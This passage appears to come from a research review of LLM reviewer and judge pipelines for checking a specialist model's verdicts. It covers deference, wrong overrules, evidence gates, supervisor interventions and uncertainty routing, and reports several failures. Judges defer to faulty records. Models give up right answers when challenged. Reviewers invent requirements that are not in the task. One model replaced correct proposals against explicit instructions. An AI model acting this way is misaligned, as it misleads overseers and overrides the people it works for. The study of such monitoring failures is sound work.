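| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

The faulty record made every judge miss errors that the judge could find on its own. When Shah and colleagues changed the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, the judges still caught only 0 to 11 of the 24 errors. A specialist that fails to mention a problem could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

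A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also restored the false alarms. The warning seems to have made the judges set the record aside and judge from the texts again. The record was right about all 48 updated documents, so a judge that had learned to weigh it against the texts would have had no reason to flag more of them.

The judges made no comment on most of the errors they missed, which looks like a failure to check but could also be deference to the record. To distinguish the two, Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors, so in those cases it could detect the conflict and had probably deferred to the record before. The other three judges chose it between zero and three times each, so they may have failed to check.

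### When reviewers don't follow

Some reviewers resist false claims well. Xie and colleagues also ran a simulated court, in which a model wrote rulings on 120 real US Supreme Court cases. They planted a false procedural fact, such as a misstatement of the lower court's decision, in one side's argument, but the model could also read the official case record, which remained correct. Across eight models, only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) presented the false fact as true. The real rate may be even lower, because an automatic judge identified these rulings, and when people checked 15 of them, a majority of the checkers confirmed only five.

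However, the models explicitly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when the prompt stated a duty to evaluate arguments by their legal merit and the evidence in the record. Stating the duty hardly changed how often they adopted the error. The low adoption rate doesn't prove that they checked, since models may remember famous court cases from their training data.

Counsel is easier to resist than Brown and colleagues' expert because counsel argues for one side, which gives a judge reason to be wary. The planted error was also a single fact that could be checked against the case record, while the expert's note gave an overall verdict with no particular claim to test. Like the expert's note, a specialist's verdict on a phone action comes from a supposedly neutral source, but its written reason may contain a claim that the reviewer can check against the screen.

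#### Errors in both directions

A reviewer may wrongly uphold an objection for reasons other than deference. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, studied systems in which one model writes a draft, a second criticises it and a third decides what to do about the criticism. The experiment tested only the third model, using fixed drafts and criticisms.

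In one example, a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, and the form also lists a "previous dose" of 15 mg from before the last increase. The draft proposes raising the dose to 25 mg, and the rules say that it must name the previous dose to return to if there are side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change. A model that just looks for the word "previous" on the form will choose 15 mg. The critic, or grader, objects to the draft in all three conditions:

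| Condition | Dose in the draft | The grader's objection | Right ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct draft | 20 mg | Wrong | Reject the objection |
| Wrong draft, reasoning stated | 15 mg | Right, and explains what returning to a dose means | Uphold the objection |
| Wrong draft, reasoning unstated | 15 mg | Right, but gives no such explanation | Uphold the objection |

A reviewer that always deferred to the grader would have an accuracy of 0% on correct drafts and 100% on wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 50%. If the test included only wrong drafts, the reviewer would get a perfect score.

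GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off scored 0.156. It upheld every wrong objection to a correct draft, but it wasn't simply deferring to the grader, because it also rejected most of the right objections to wrong drafts. It upheld 42.5% of those with stated reasoning and 20% of those without. Its overall score is the average of 0 on correct drafts and 31.25% on wrong ones. Both kinds of error favoured the dose labelled "previous". The model was matching words on the form, and it agreed with the grader only when the grader did the same. Gemini 3 Pro scored up to 0.965. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.000, but it had helped to write the examples.

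In total, the six models, including GPT-5.2, also made mistakes in both directions. They erred most often when the grader was wrong, in 1,310 of 4,200 trials, but they also rejected 895 of 4,200 correct objections that lacked an explanation. When the grader explained its objections, wrong rejections fell to 178. A specialist's reasons can therefore keep a reviewer from wrongly overruling it.

Ekekezie concludes that deference alone can't explain the results, and the errors in both directions support this well. Deference could still have played a part. A few configurations upheld every correct objection and also some wrong ones, as a deferential model would, but they account for only 66 of the 1,310 wrong acceptances. The experiment had no condition without a grader, so it can't show how much the grader's opinion changed any ruling. It also covers only ten examples, which all depend on the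 word "previous".

### Warnings, more reasoning and hidden error labels

A one-line warning is the simplest remedy, and it often reduces deference. Brown and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Harmful flips fell from 18% to 5%, but helpful flips also fell, from 30% to 12%. As with the faulty record, the judge behaved more as it did without the note. The researchers knew what kind of note to warn against when they wrote the instruction, so a more general warning would probably have a smaller effect.

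Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a warning and an instruction to reason step by step on the business messages. In each pair of figures, the first is with no label visible and the second with a wrong label visible:

| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Right label on the classifier's errors | Right label on the other messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Disregard earlier scores and labels | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% |
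| Reason step by step | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% |

With the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected about as many errors when it saw the wrong label as it did with neither the label nor the warning. But a warning did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. Information about a prior score lowered its score by 0.43 points without a warning and by 0.46 with one. The drop grew to 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

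On the messages, step-by-step reasoning led to the most corrections when the label was hidden, but it also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the messages the classifier had got right. More reasoning seems to help mainly when the reviewer has misunderstood the case. In Ekekezie's experiment, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.156 with no reasoning to 0.942 at its highest reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.965 at its low setting, at about 5% of the cost per trial. Reasoning is less promising against over-trust, because an over-trusting judge already has the right answer. When Brown and colleagues made Sonnet 4.6 cite specific evidence for every requirement, harmful flips fell only from 18% to 16%.

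Ekekezie also tried removing the grader's error labels, such as "hallucination" and a risk level, while keeping its written analysis. Balanced accuracy changed significantly in only 4 of 21 configurations, improving by 0.04 to 0.12 in those four. The clearest gains came from models upholding more correct objections, whereas if the labels had been causing deference, removing them should have made the models reject more objections, both correct and incorrect. Ekekezie attributes the gains to removing a distraction, because some models' responses had focused on whether a mistake really counted as a "hallucination" instead of whether the dose was wrong.

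The specialist's wording may matter more than its labels. When Brown and colleagues stated in a note that the listed errors were present, Sonnet 4.6 marked 65% of those it had left unmarked when working alone. When they wrote instead that an expert had flagged the same errors and that someone should verify them, it marked 22%. Developers could therefore present the specialist's output to the reviewer as something to test, such as "check whether a tap can delete this alarm", rather than as a finding.

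### Blind review and what it gives up

Blind review hides the specialist's verdict, so the reviewer doesn't have to resist it. This works only if nothing else in the reviewer's input reveals the verdict, as Chaughule and colleagues found when they audited a system for spotting illicit Bitcoin transactions. One agent gathers evidence about a transaction, then a language model judges the transaction using a prompt that includes a risk score from a separate detector. When the researchers changed the score, the judge's verdict tended to change with it. This happened with all four models they tested when the evidence consisted of anonymised numbers. When the evidence stated the facts openly, stronger models decided correctly.

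Hiding the score from the judge did not solve the problem, because the agent that gathered the evidence had seen risk scores and the evidence still reflected them. A specialist that chooses which screenshots or log entries to pass on can sway the reviewer in the same way.

Honor's reviewer could judge most cases blind, because the instruction, the screen and the proposed action don't come from the specialist. The specialist's judgment could still leak in two ways. First, the specialist writes a correction only when it rejects an action, so a reviewer that sees two candidate actions can infer the verdict. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to judge the agent's action before seeing the correction. Second, if the system applies corrections while the agent is working, the history of earlier steps will contain some of the specialist's choices.

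The main drawback of blind review is that the reviewer never reads the specialist's reasons, so it can't learn from them. Those reasons might include, for example, the fact that only a long press deletes an alarm in a certain clock app.

This cost can exceed the harm that deference does. Suppose that a specialist gets 150 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and that a reviewer judging blind objects to 60 of those and to 85 of the 850 right ones. If all its objections take effect, there are 25 fewer correct verdicts than without a review. Now suppose that the reviewer sees the verdicts and changes its mind as often as Opus 4.7 did, which means that it drops 38% of its right objections and 65% of its wrong ones. That leaves 37 catches and 30 wrong overrules, a gain of 7. Deference has cost 23 catches, but it has also prevented 55 wrong overrules. (The rates come from notes that the researchers wrote,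 not from a real specialist, so they only illustrate the trade.)

Seeing the specialist's verdict leads the reviewer to drop some objections it would have made blind. This improves the review when more of the dropped objections are wrong than right, which is likely when the specialist is strong. On Honor's moderate cases, for example, almost every blind objection from GPT-4o would be a mistake. Blind review is more useful when the specialist is weak, or when the reviewer defers to verdicts whether they are right or wrong.

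Developers can keep some of the advantages of both blind and informed review by having the reviewer judge the case blind first, then showing it the specialist's verdict and reasons before it gives a final ruling. Comparing the two answers shows which objections the reviewer dropped, and a labelled sample shows how many of those were right. This takes a second call to the model, and the reviewer may anchor on its first answer. Using a fresh session for the second judgement avoids this anchoring, but the system then has two rulings and needs a rule for which one counts.

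## Wrong overruling, and rules for when a reviewer's change takes effect

A reviewer that never deferred would still reverse some correct verdicts. On Honor's moderate cases, GPT-4o did this at least 12 times in every 1,000, which was enough to make the pair less accurate than the specialist alone. Developers can try to improve the reviewer's judgement or restrict which of its changes take effect.

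### Why a reviewer reverses right verdicts

Some reviewers find faults because the prompt asks for them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models decide whether short Python programs met a written requirement. Every program came in a correct version and a version with a bug. The plainest prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest told the model to explain any "no" and then repair the code. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks:

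| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked for a repair than when it asked only for yes or no. The effect was largest for GPT-4o, Honor's reviewer. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 4 fewer buggy programs and rejected 77 more correct ones.

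The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation and the repair, so faulty written reasoning probably didn't cause the extra rejections. A more likely cause is that the model has two more steps to complete after "no" and none after "yes". Jin and Chen's results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

A reviewer may also lack a rule that the specialist knows, as with the alarm that only a long press deletes, and may then judge by a rule it made up. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 14.1% of them, the model relied on a requirement that was not in the task, and in 11.7% it misread a stated requirement. In almost half (48.2%), it claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming any input on which the program would fail. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program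 and the model's repair against tests, so that the objection no longer depends only on the model's claim.

Some models also seem to treat making a change as proof that they have done the review. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems and gave the same solutions to different reviewers. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own work, it rejected 41 of its 48 wrong answers but also 18 of its 52 right ones. A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 27 of the wrong answers and only one of the right ones. Self-review raised the final score from 52 to 58, while review by gpt-oss-20b raised it to 64, so a developer who compared only how many wrong answers each reviewer caught would choose the less effective one.

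We can't infer a motive from those counts, since a reviewer with very strict standards would produce them too. They also make gpt-oss-20b look slightly better than it is, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted them as acceptances.

### Leaving the decision to the first model

Tanveer's reviewers sent critiques back to Flash-Lite, which then wrote a revision, so they couldn't change an answer themselves. This let Flash-Lite keep a right answer despite a bad critique, and it kept 15 of the 18 right answers that self-review rejected. Self-review looked fairly harmless only because Flash-Lite kept so many. If it had changed all 18, the final score would have been 43, well below the 52 it achieved without any review.

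A system like Honor's could work the same way, with the specialist reconsidering its verdict whenever the reviewer objects. But some models give up right answers when challenged. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) tested five models on 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After a model had answered, the researchers told it that another assistant disagreed, without giving any reason. When they described that assistant as a specialist in the field, accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers, compared with 10.0% when the assistant was anonymous.

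All five models changed their wrong answers more readily than their right ones, but none reached the break-even ratio. In a smaller test with newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 reached it. Tang and Lin also tried a prompt that demanded evidence before the model changed its answer. This cut harmful reversals from 171 to 76 when the other assistant gave only an answer, but it helped less when the disagreement came with an argument, as a reviewer's objection normally does. The specialist's consent is therefore a weak safeguard unless developers have measured how often the specialist gives up a right verdict.

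### The same review under two rules

The alternative is a fixed rule for when the reviewer's change takes effect. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compares two such rules on the same reviews.

In the main set of tasks, one model proposes a policy and another reviews the proposal. Each task has seven invented interest groups, each with a preferred position and a weight, and seven policies to choose from. One group is protected, so the policy must lie within a set distance of that group's position. Several policies meet this limit, and the right choice is the one among them with the smallest total weighted distance from all seven groups.

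A proposal can be in one of three states:

- It is correct.
- It violates the limit.
- It complies with the limit, but another compliant policy has a smaller total distance.

Ali put one proposal of each kind into each of 96 tasks, which made 288 reviews per model. The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two open models that Ali ran in compressed form on a single computer. For each proposal, the reviewer filled in a form with the proposal's figures, a judgement on whether it violated the limit, a recommended policy and that policy's figures.

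Ali then applied both rules to the same completed form. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the decision if a program can read the form. The reviewer may recommend the original proposal. Under the *evidence gate*, the recommendation takes effect only if the form correctly shows that the proposal violates the limit and that the replacement complies. A program checks the figures against the task data, and if the check fails, the original proposal stands. Because the reviews are identical, any difference in the outcome comes from the rule.

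Under broad override, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with a worse policy. The evidence gate necessarily preserved all 96, because a correct proposal contains no violation to prove. It also kept every repair that replaced a violating proposal with the best policy. The gate did block improvements to the 96 compliant but suboptimal proposals, but there were few to block, because Qwen had found the best policy in only 2 of those cases and Mistral in 6.

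The gate was much more expensive in a second set of tasks, where the models chose among portfolios of public projects. A portfolio had to stay within a budget and serve a minimum share of a protected group, and the best one brought the most public benefit. The table shows how many percentage points the gate added to or took from the share of best choices, compared with broad override:

| Proposals | Policy tasks, Qwen | Policy tasks, Mistral | Portfolios, Qwen | Portfolios, Mistral |
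|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +88.5 | +88.5 | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| In violation | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Compliant but not the best | −2.1 | −6.3 | −51.0 | −87.5 |

The experiment measures the size of the gate's effect in those two rows. As Ali points out, the plus and minus signs were known in advance, because the gate can only help when a proposal is correct and can only hurt when a proposal is compliant but not the best.

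#### Why the reviewers spoiled so many correct policies

The most likely explanation is that the models treated the protected group's limit as something to maximise. Ali also had each model make its own proposals for the 96 policy tasks. Most were compliant but not the best (74 from Qwen and 89 from Mistral), and nearly all of those (68 and 88) were the option that suited the protected group most. A reviewer that made the same mistake would replace a correct policy with the protected group's favourite, as if the rules required it.

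An earlier test supports this. When only one policy met the limit, so that complying with the limit settled the choice, the reviewers changed just 8 and 5 of 96 correct proposals to wrong ones. The rate of 85 in 96 therefore applies to tasks in which the reviewer has to choose among several acceptable options, not to these models' reviews of correct decisions in general.

#### Which rule wins depends on the proposals

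The overall effect of the gate is

Δ = π_C·δ_C + π_V·δ_V + π_U·δ_U,

where each π is the share of proposals that are correct (C), in violation (V) or compliant but not the best (U), and each δ is the gate's effect on that kind of proposal, from the table. Suppose there are no violations. On portfolios reviewed by Qwen, the gate then wins if the share of correct proposals exceeds 51.0 / (59.4 + 51.0), or 46.2%. With Mistral, the threshold is 68.3%. On the policy tasks, the thresholds are only 2.3% and 6.6%.

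These figures measure only whether the final choice was the best one. If violations are much worse than missed improvements, the gate looks better, because broad override also let the reviewers introduce new violations. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, the gate raised the share of compliant portfolios by 28.5 percentage points with Qwen and 4.2 with Mistral.

### A choice to retain, replace or escalate

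Ali's form always asked for a recommendation, which might itself have encouraged changes, much as Jin and Chen's repair request did. In a follow-up, Ali therefore added a field with three options. The reviewer should *retain* a proposal that met both duties, *replace* it only if a named alternative was better, and *escalate* if it couldn't verify the comparison. Each model reviewed 48 proposals of each kind:

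| Proposals | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Retained all 48 | Replaced all 48 |
| In violation | Retained 19, made 27 compliant | Made 47 compliant |
| Compliant but not the best | Retained all 48 | Replaced 46: found the best in 30, created 5 violations |

With the new option, Qwen stopped spoiling correct proposals, but Mistral did slightly worse. On the same 48 tasks, Mistral left 5 correct proposals intact with the old form and none with the new one. Both models copied every figure onto the form correctly, so Mistral's mistakes didn't come from misreading the table. Mistral replaced correct proposals despite an explicit instruction to keep them, which is the clearest sign in these experiments of a model acting as if its task were to make changes.

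Because Qwen was cautious, it also left 19 violations uncorrected and improved none of the compliant proposals. The evidence gate did not change Qwen's results. For Mistral, the gate preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the 5 new violations, but it also blocked the 30 improvements.

Neither model escalated any cases. The tasks supplied all the necessary figures, so a perfect reviewer wouldn't have needed to escalate, but Mistral was wrong about every correct proposal and never reported any doubt.

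#### Stronger judges also avoid undecided verdicts

Newer and larger models show a similar reluctance. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked judges to check claims against evidence and answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

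Xu gave four more recent judges 150 claims labelled "conflicting". Mistral Small 4 picked a side on 21.3% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 30%, and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%. The prompt described "conflicting" in detail, told the judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, and gave three examples. With a neutral prompt that only listed the four labels with short definitions, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%. The judges also picked a side on some claims where the right label was "not enough evidence".

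Two of the judges could often see the conflict. In a separate session, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims with one-sided evidence that they had judged correctly, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. (The question didn't work reliably with the other two judges.)

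Xu then had the judges list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. Three of the four picked a side less often. GPT-5.6 Terra stopped picking a side on a net 17 conflicting claims, but it also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims "conflicting". A confidence threshold didn't solve the problem either, because the original panel was nearly as confident when it wrongly picked a side (0.90 on average) as when it correctly picked one (0.93).

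Some of these errors may be defensible judgements. When two people independently relabelled 20 of the claims, they agreed on only 10, and they never both labelled the same claim a true conflict. The exact rates therefore depend on the dataset's labels. The rise under the neutral prompt is more reliable because it was measured with the same judges on the same claims. A developer who lets a reviewer answer "neither" should explain in detail when to use that answer, then check on known cases that the reviewer uses it correctly.

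### What carries over to a reviewer of verdicts

Honor's selection formula is a form of broad override, since Li and colleagues describe no program that checks the reviewer's reasons before its choice takes effect. Ali's experiment suggests an easy test for such a system. Because a rule about authority doesn't change what the reviewer writes, developers could apply several rules to one set of recorded reviews and compare the results with the labels, without running the reviewer again.

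The measured rates are much less likely to carry over to GPT-4o reviewing a specialist. Ali's models were small, and each reviewed tasks for which its own proposals would have been poor. The tasks were synthetic, with seven options in a table. GPT-4o could easily overturn far fewer correct verdicts, or make a different kind of mistake.

The three states don't match either, because a verdict is either right or wrong and has no state for "complies but could be better." A correction can comply and still have a better alternative. For example, if an agent needs to open the Bluetooth settings, the specialist might propose going through the main menu when a shortcut is on the screen. A gate that allows a change only when an error is proven would keep the longer route.

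The hardest part is the check itself. Ali's program could verify a violation because the task data contained the distance and the limit. Some objections in phone tasks are nearly as easy to verify. In the cinema booking, the reviewer could quote "Saturday" from the instruction and "Friday" from the screen, and a program could confirm that both words were there and didn't match. But no simple program can confirm that opening an alarm is a sensible first step towards deleting it.

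Even the cinema case would fail Ali's gate as written, because the gate also requires a compliant replacement and there was none, so the bad click would stay in place. For training data, a better rule would remove an example with a proven violation even without a replacement.

False rejects need a different rule. To restore an action that the specialist rejected, the reviewer would have to prove that the action violates nothing, which is usually much harder than pointing to one violation. It would be more practical to require evidence from the specialist. The reviewer could restore a rejected action unless the specialist names a rule and a program confirms that the action breaks it.

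Any gate is also limited by the accuracy of the rules it checks. If it used the rules that labelled Honor's training data, it would stop the reviewer from restoring the valid but unusual actions those rules mislabel. More detailed forms don't necessarily help. When Ali required the reviewer to copy one more figure, Mistral found the best policy more often (34 times in 288, up from 24), but 38 of its 288 forms became unreadable.

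### Pricing false alarms against the damage prevented

Accuracy gives a catch and a wrong overrule equal weight, but in use one may matter far more than the other, especially if the reviewer acts while the agent is working. Li and colleagues describe their reward model as an "active controller" during execution, and in that role a wrong overrule changes what happens on the phone instead of just adding a bad example to a dataset.

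Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured both effects experimentally. Their agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and recalling products. A second model, the supervisor, saw every irreversible action before the agent carried it out. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run, and it didn't know whether the run would fail.

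To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to the moment before the action. They carried out the supervisor's replacement and let the agent continue by itself, five times. They did the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, because an agent sometimes recovers without help. The score is

success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action − 5 points.

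The 5 points are a fixed charge for interrupting the agent. A supervisor that never intervenes in a run scores 0 for it. The test had 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success, and an intervention in one of those 25 counts as a false alarm:

| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs | False alarms | Net score | Net score at a 20-point charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 | +18.6 |
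| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 | +16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 | +11.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 | +7.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 | +6.9 |

The false alarms themselves did almost no harm. On runs that were heading for success, their average effect before the charge was between 0 and +0.8 points, mostly because the agent still completed its task afterwards. Almost all of the points lost to false alarms therefore come from the charge, which Canale and Soulis chose. The supervisors ranked in the same order at charges of 0, 5, 10 and 20 points.

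That stability depends on the mix of runs, though, because 71% of them were failing. Suppose instead that only 50 of 1,000 runs are failing, that the rates in the table hold and that false alarms cost nothing beyond the 5 points. GPT-6 Luna would intervene in all 50 failing runs and gain 27.9 points on each, for a total of about 1,400. It would also raise 304 false alarms, at a cost of 1,520, so the agent would be better off without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 would gain about 1,530 points and lose only 190. (With only 25 successful runs in the test, the false-alarm rates are rough.)

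The results also suggest that a reviewer shouldn't be chosen for the quality of its explanations. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a whole failed run and knew that it had failed, its single correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points, among the best results of 13 models. As a live supervisor on the same runs, it raised the rate by only 30.6 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterward. Canale and Soulis found a clear gap of this kind in only one of the four models they compared, and all their results come from one simulated shop.

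The same pricing works for a reviewer of verdicts. Let B be the damage that a catch prevents, H the damage that a wrong overrule does, and λ the fixed cost of any reversal. The average value of review per verdict is then

V = e·c·(B − λ) − (1 − e)·w·(H + λ).

When B = H = 1 and λ = 0, this is the earlier formula for the change in accuracy. The earlier hypothetical reviewer, which makes about 11 catches and 39 wrong overrules in 1,000 verdicts, lowers accuracy. If reversals carry no fixed penalty, it is still worth having when a catch prevents more than 3.6 times the damage that a wrong overrule does. That could be true of an agent that makes payments, where a catch stops money going to the wrong person and a wrong overrule only makes the agent ask again.

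Developers of a phone agent could estimate B and H by replay if they can restore the phone's earlier state and check automatically whether the task succeeded. They would run the agent several times from the action the specialist's verdict favours and several times from the one the reviewer's verdict favours. Replay would also avoid a flaw in Honor's labels, because it would count a valid but unusual action as right whenever the action led to the goal.

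## Which verdicts reach the reviewer

Honor's reviewer checks all of the specialist's verdicts. Developers could instead send it only the uncertain verdicts, only the rejections, only the acceptances, or a random sample. Checking fewer verdicts saves calls to a large model. It can also make the final verdicts more accurate, because the reviewer can't wrongly overrule verdicts it doesn't check.

### The policies compared on the same verdicts

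In the earlier example, the specialist judges 1,000 phone actions. It accepts 720, 60 of them wrongly, and rejects 280, 40 of them wrongly. Suppose it marks 200 of these verdicts as uncertain, including 60 of its 100 errors, and the reviewer reverses half of the wrong verdicts it sees and 5% of the right ones.

| Verdicts reviewed | Calls to the reviewer | Catches | Wrong overrules | Change in right verdicts | Errors that review can't reach |
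|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | +5 | None |
| Uncertain ones | 200 | 30 | 7 | +23 | 40 confident errors |
| Rejections | 280 | 20 | 12 | +8 | 60 false accepts |
| Acceptances | 720 | 30 | 33 | −3 | 40 false rejects |
| Random sample | 200 | 10 | 9 | +1 | About 80 errors outside the sample |

Reviewing 200 uncertain verdicts does more good than reviewing all 1,000. This reviewer's catch rate is ten times its wrong-overrule rate, so by the break-even condition it helps only where more than one verdict in 11 is wrong. The uncertain verdicts are wrong 30% of the time and the confident ones 5% of the time, so reviewing the confident ones costs 18 right verdicts. (The table assumes the same two rates for every group. Cases that are hard for the specialist may be hard for the reviewer too, which would shrink the gain.)

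Which one-sided policy is better depends on which error matters more. Honor's training formula penalizes a false accept by 0.5 and a false reject by 0.2. Under those penalties, reviewing only acceptances lowers the total penalty by 8.4, because it removes 30 false accepts (15) and adds 33 false rejects (6.6). Reviewing only rejections raises the total by 2, because it removes 20 false rejects (4) and adds 12 false accepts (6). Reviewing only acceptances is therefore the better policy here, although it looked harmful because it slightly increases the number of errors.

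In a system like Honor's, reviewing only acceptances would also let the corrections attached to the specialist's rejections enter the agent's training data unchecked.

Although a random sample is a poor way to fix errors, it is useful for measuring them because every error has the same chance of being included, even those the selective policies miss.

### Sending on the uncertain verdicts

The difficulty with the second policy is getting a model to indicate when it is likely to be wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, developed one way to do this and used it while training a language model. Their first evaluator is a reward model with 8 billion parameters that takes a request and two answers and returns one number, which is positive if it scores the first answer higher. When the reward model is uncertain, the system sends the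 comparison to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

A reward model can be uncertain because two answers are about equally good, or because the pair is unlike anything in its training data. Xu and colleagues send only the unfamiliar pairs to a stronger judge. A stronger judge is little help with close calls, because people themselves may disagree about them, but it may well judge unfamiliar subjects more accurately.

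#### How the system measures unfamiliarity

The method is called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process). The reward model first turns the request and the two answers into a long list of numbers, h, which is its last internal representation. A fixed random formula converts h into a list of features, φ. After training, the researchers freeze the model and run through the training data once more to compute a matrix, Σ, which records how well the training pairs cover each combination of features. The uncertainty of a new pair is

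u = √(1 + λ·φᵀΣφ),

where λ is a scaling factor. The term φᵀΣφ is small when the training data contained many similar pairs and grows as the new pair moves away from them, so u starts at 1 and rises with unfamiliarity. The system also divides the model's raw preference by u, which pulls its preferences on unfamiliar pairs towards zero.

If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds by hand. On RewardBench, a threshold of 1.45 sent 1.9% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1, and a threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5%. The threshold therefore controls how many pairs DeepSeek-R1 judges, but it does not guarantee any level of accuracy for the verdicts that stay with the reward model.

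#### How the judge's answer enters the training

For each request, the model in training writes four answers, and the system compares them in pairs. The preference for answer i over answer j, written p(i, j), comes from the reward model if the pair is familiar and from the judge if it isn't. The judge only reports that one answer is better or that they tie. The system converts a win into ln((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is a small number, a loss into the same number with a minus sign, and a tie into zero. Each answer's advantage is its average preference over the other three:

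A_i = [sum of p(i, j) over the other answers j] / 3

The training step is a policy-gradient update. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of A_i.

The judge's rulings can weigh heavily in that average. Suppose the reward model prefers the first answer to the second by 0.6 and to the third by 0.3, and the judge prefers the fourth answer to the first. If ε is 1%, the judge's ruling counts as −4.6, which outweighs the reward model's two preferences and makes the first answer's advantage (0.6 + 0.3 − 4.6)/3, or about −1.2. Xu and colleagues justify the large values by assuming that the judge is strong, but a mistaken ruling would have the same weight.

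In this design, the judge compares the two answers without seeing the reward model's preference, and its ruling always replaces that preference.

#### Results against random routing

To test whether the uncertainty measure helps, Xu and colleagues compared it with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over each benchmark's categories:

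| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |

The reward model alone scored 87.3 on RewardBench and 68.0 on RM-Bench, and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3 and 88.1. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 86% of the gain from sending every pair, compared with 36% for random routing.

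The judge takes longer over uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time with uncertainty routing. Sending 24.1% of RewardBench to the judge took 540 seconds with uncertainty routing and 361 seconds with random routing. Random routing could send 42.5% of the pairs in 541 seconds, but its accuracy was then 89.1%, still below the 90.6% that uncertainty routing reached in about the same time.

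Within RewardBench, uncertainty routing worked best on the chat questions. With 42.5% of all pairs routed, accuracy on them was 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for the judge alone. On the safety questions, random routing beat uncertainty routing at the two highest rates, by 90.2% to 89.8% and by 91.6% to 90.0%. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they are what we would expect if the reward model made many of its safety errors on pairs that resembled its training data.

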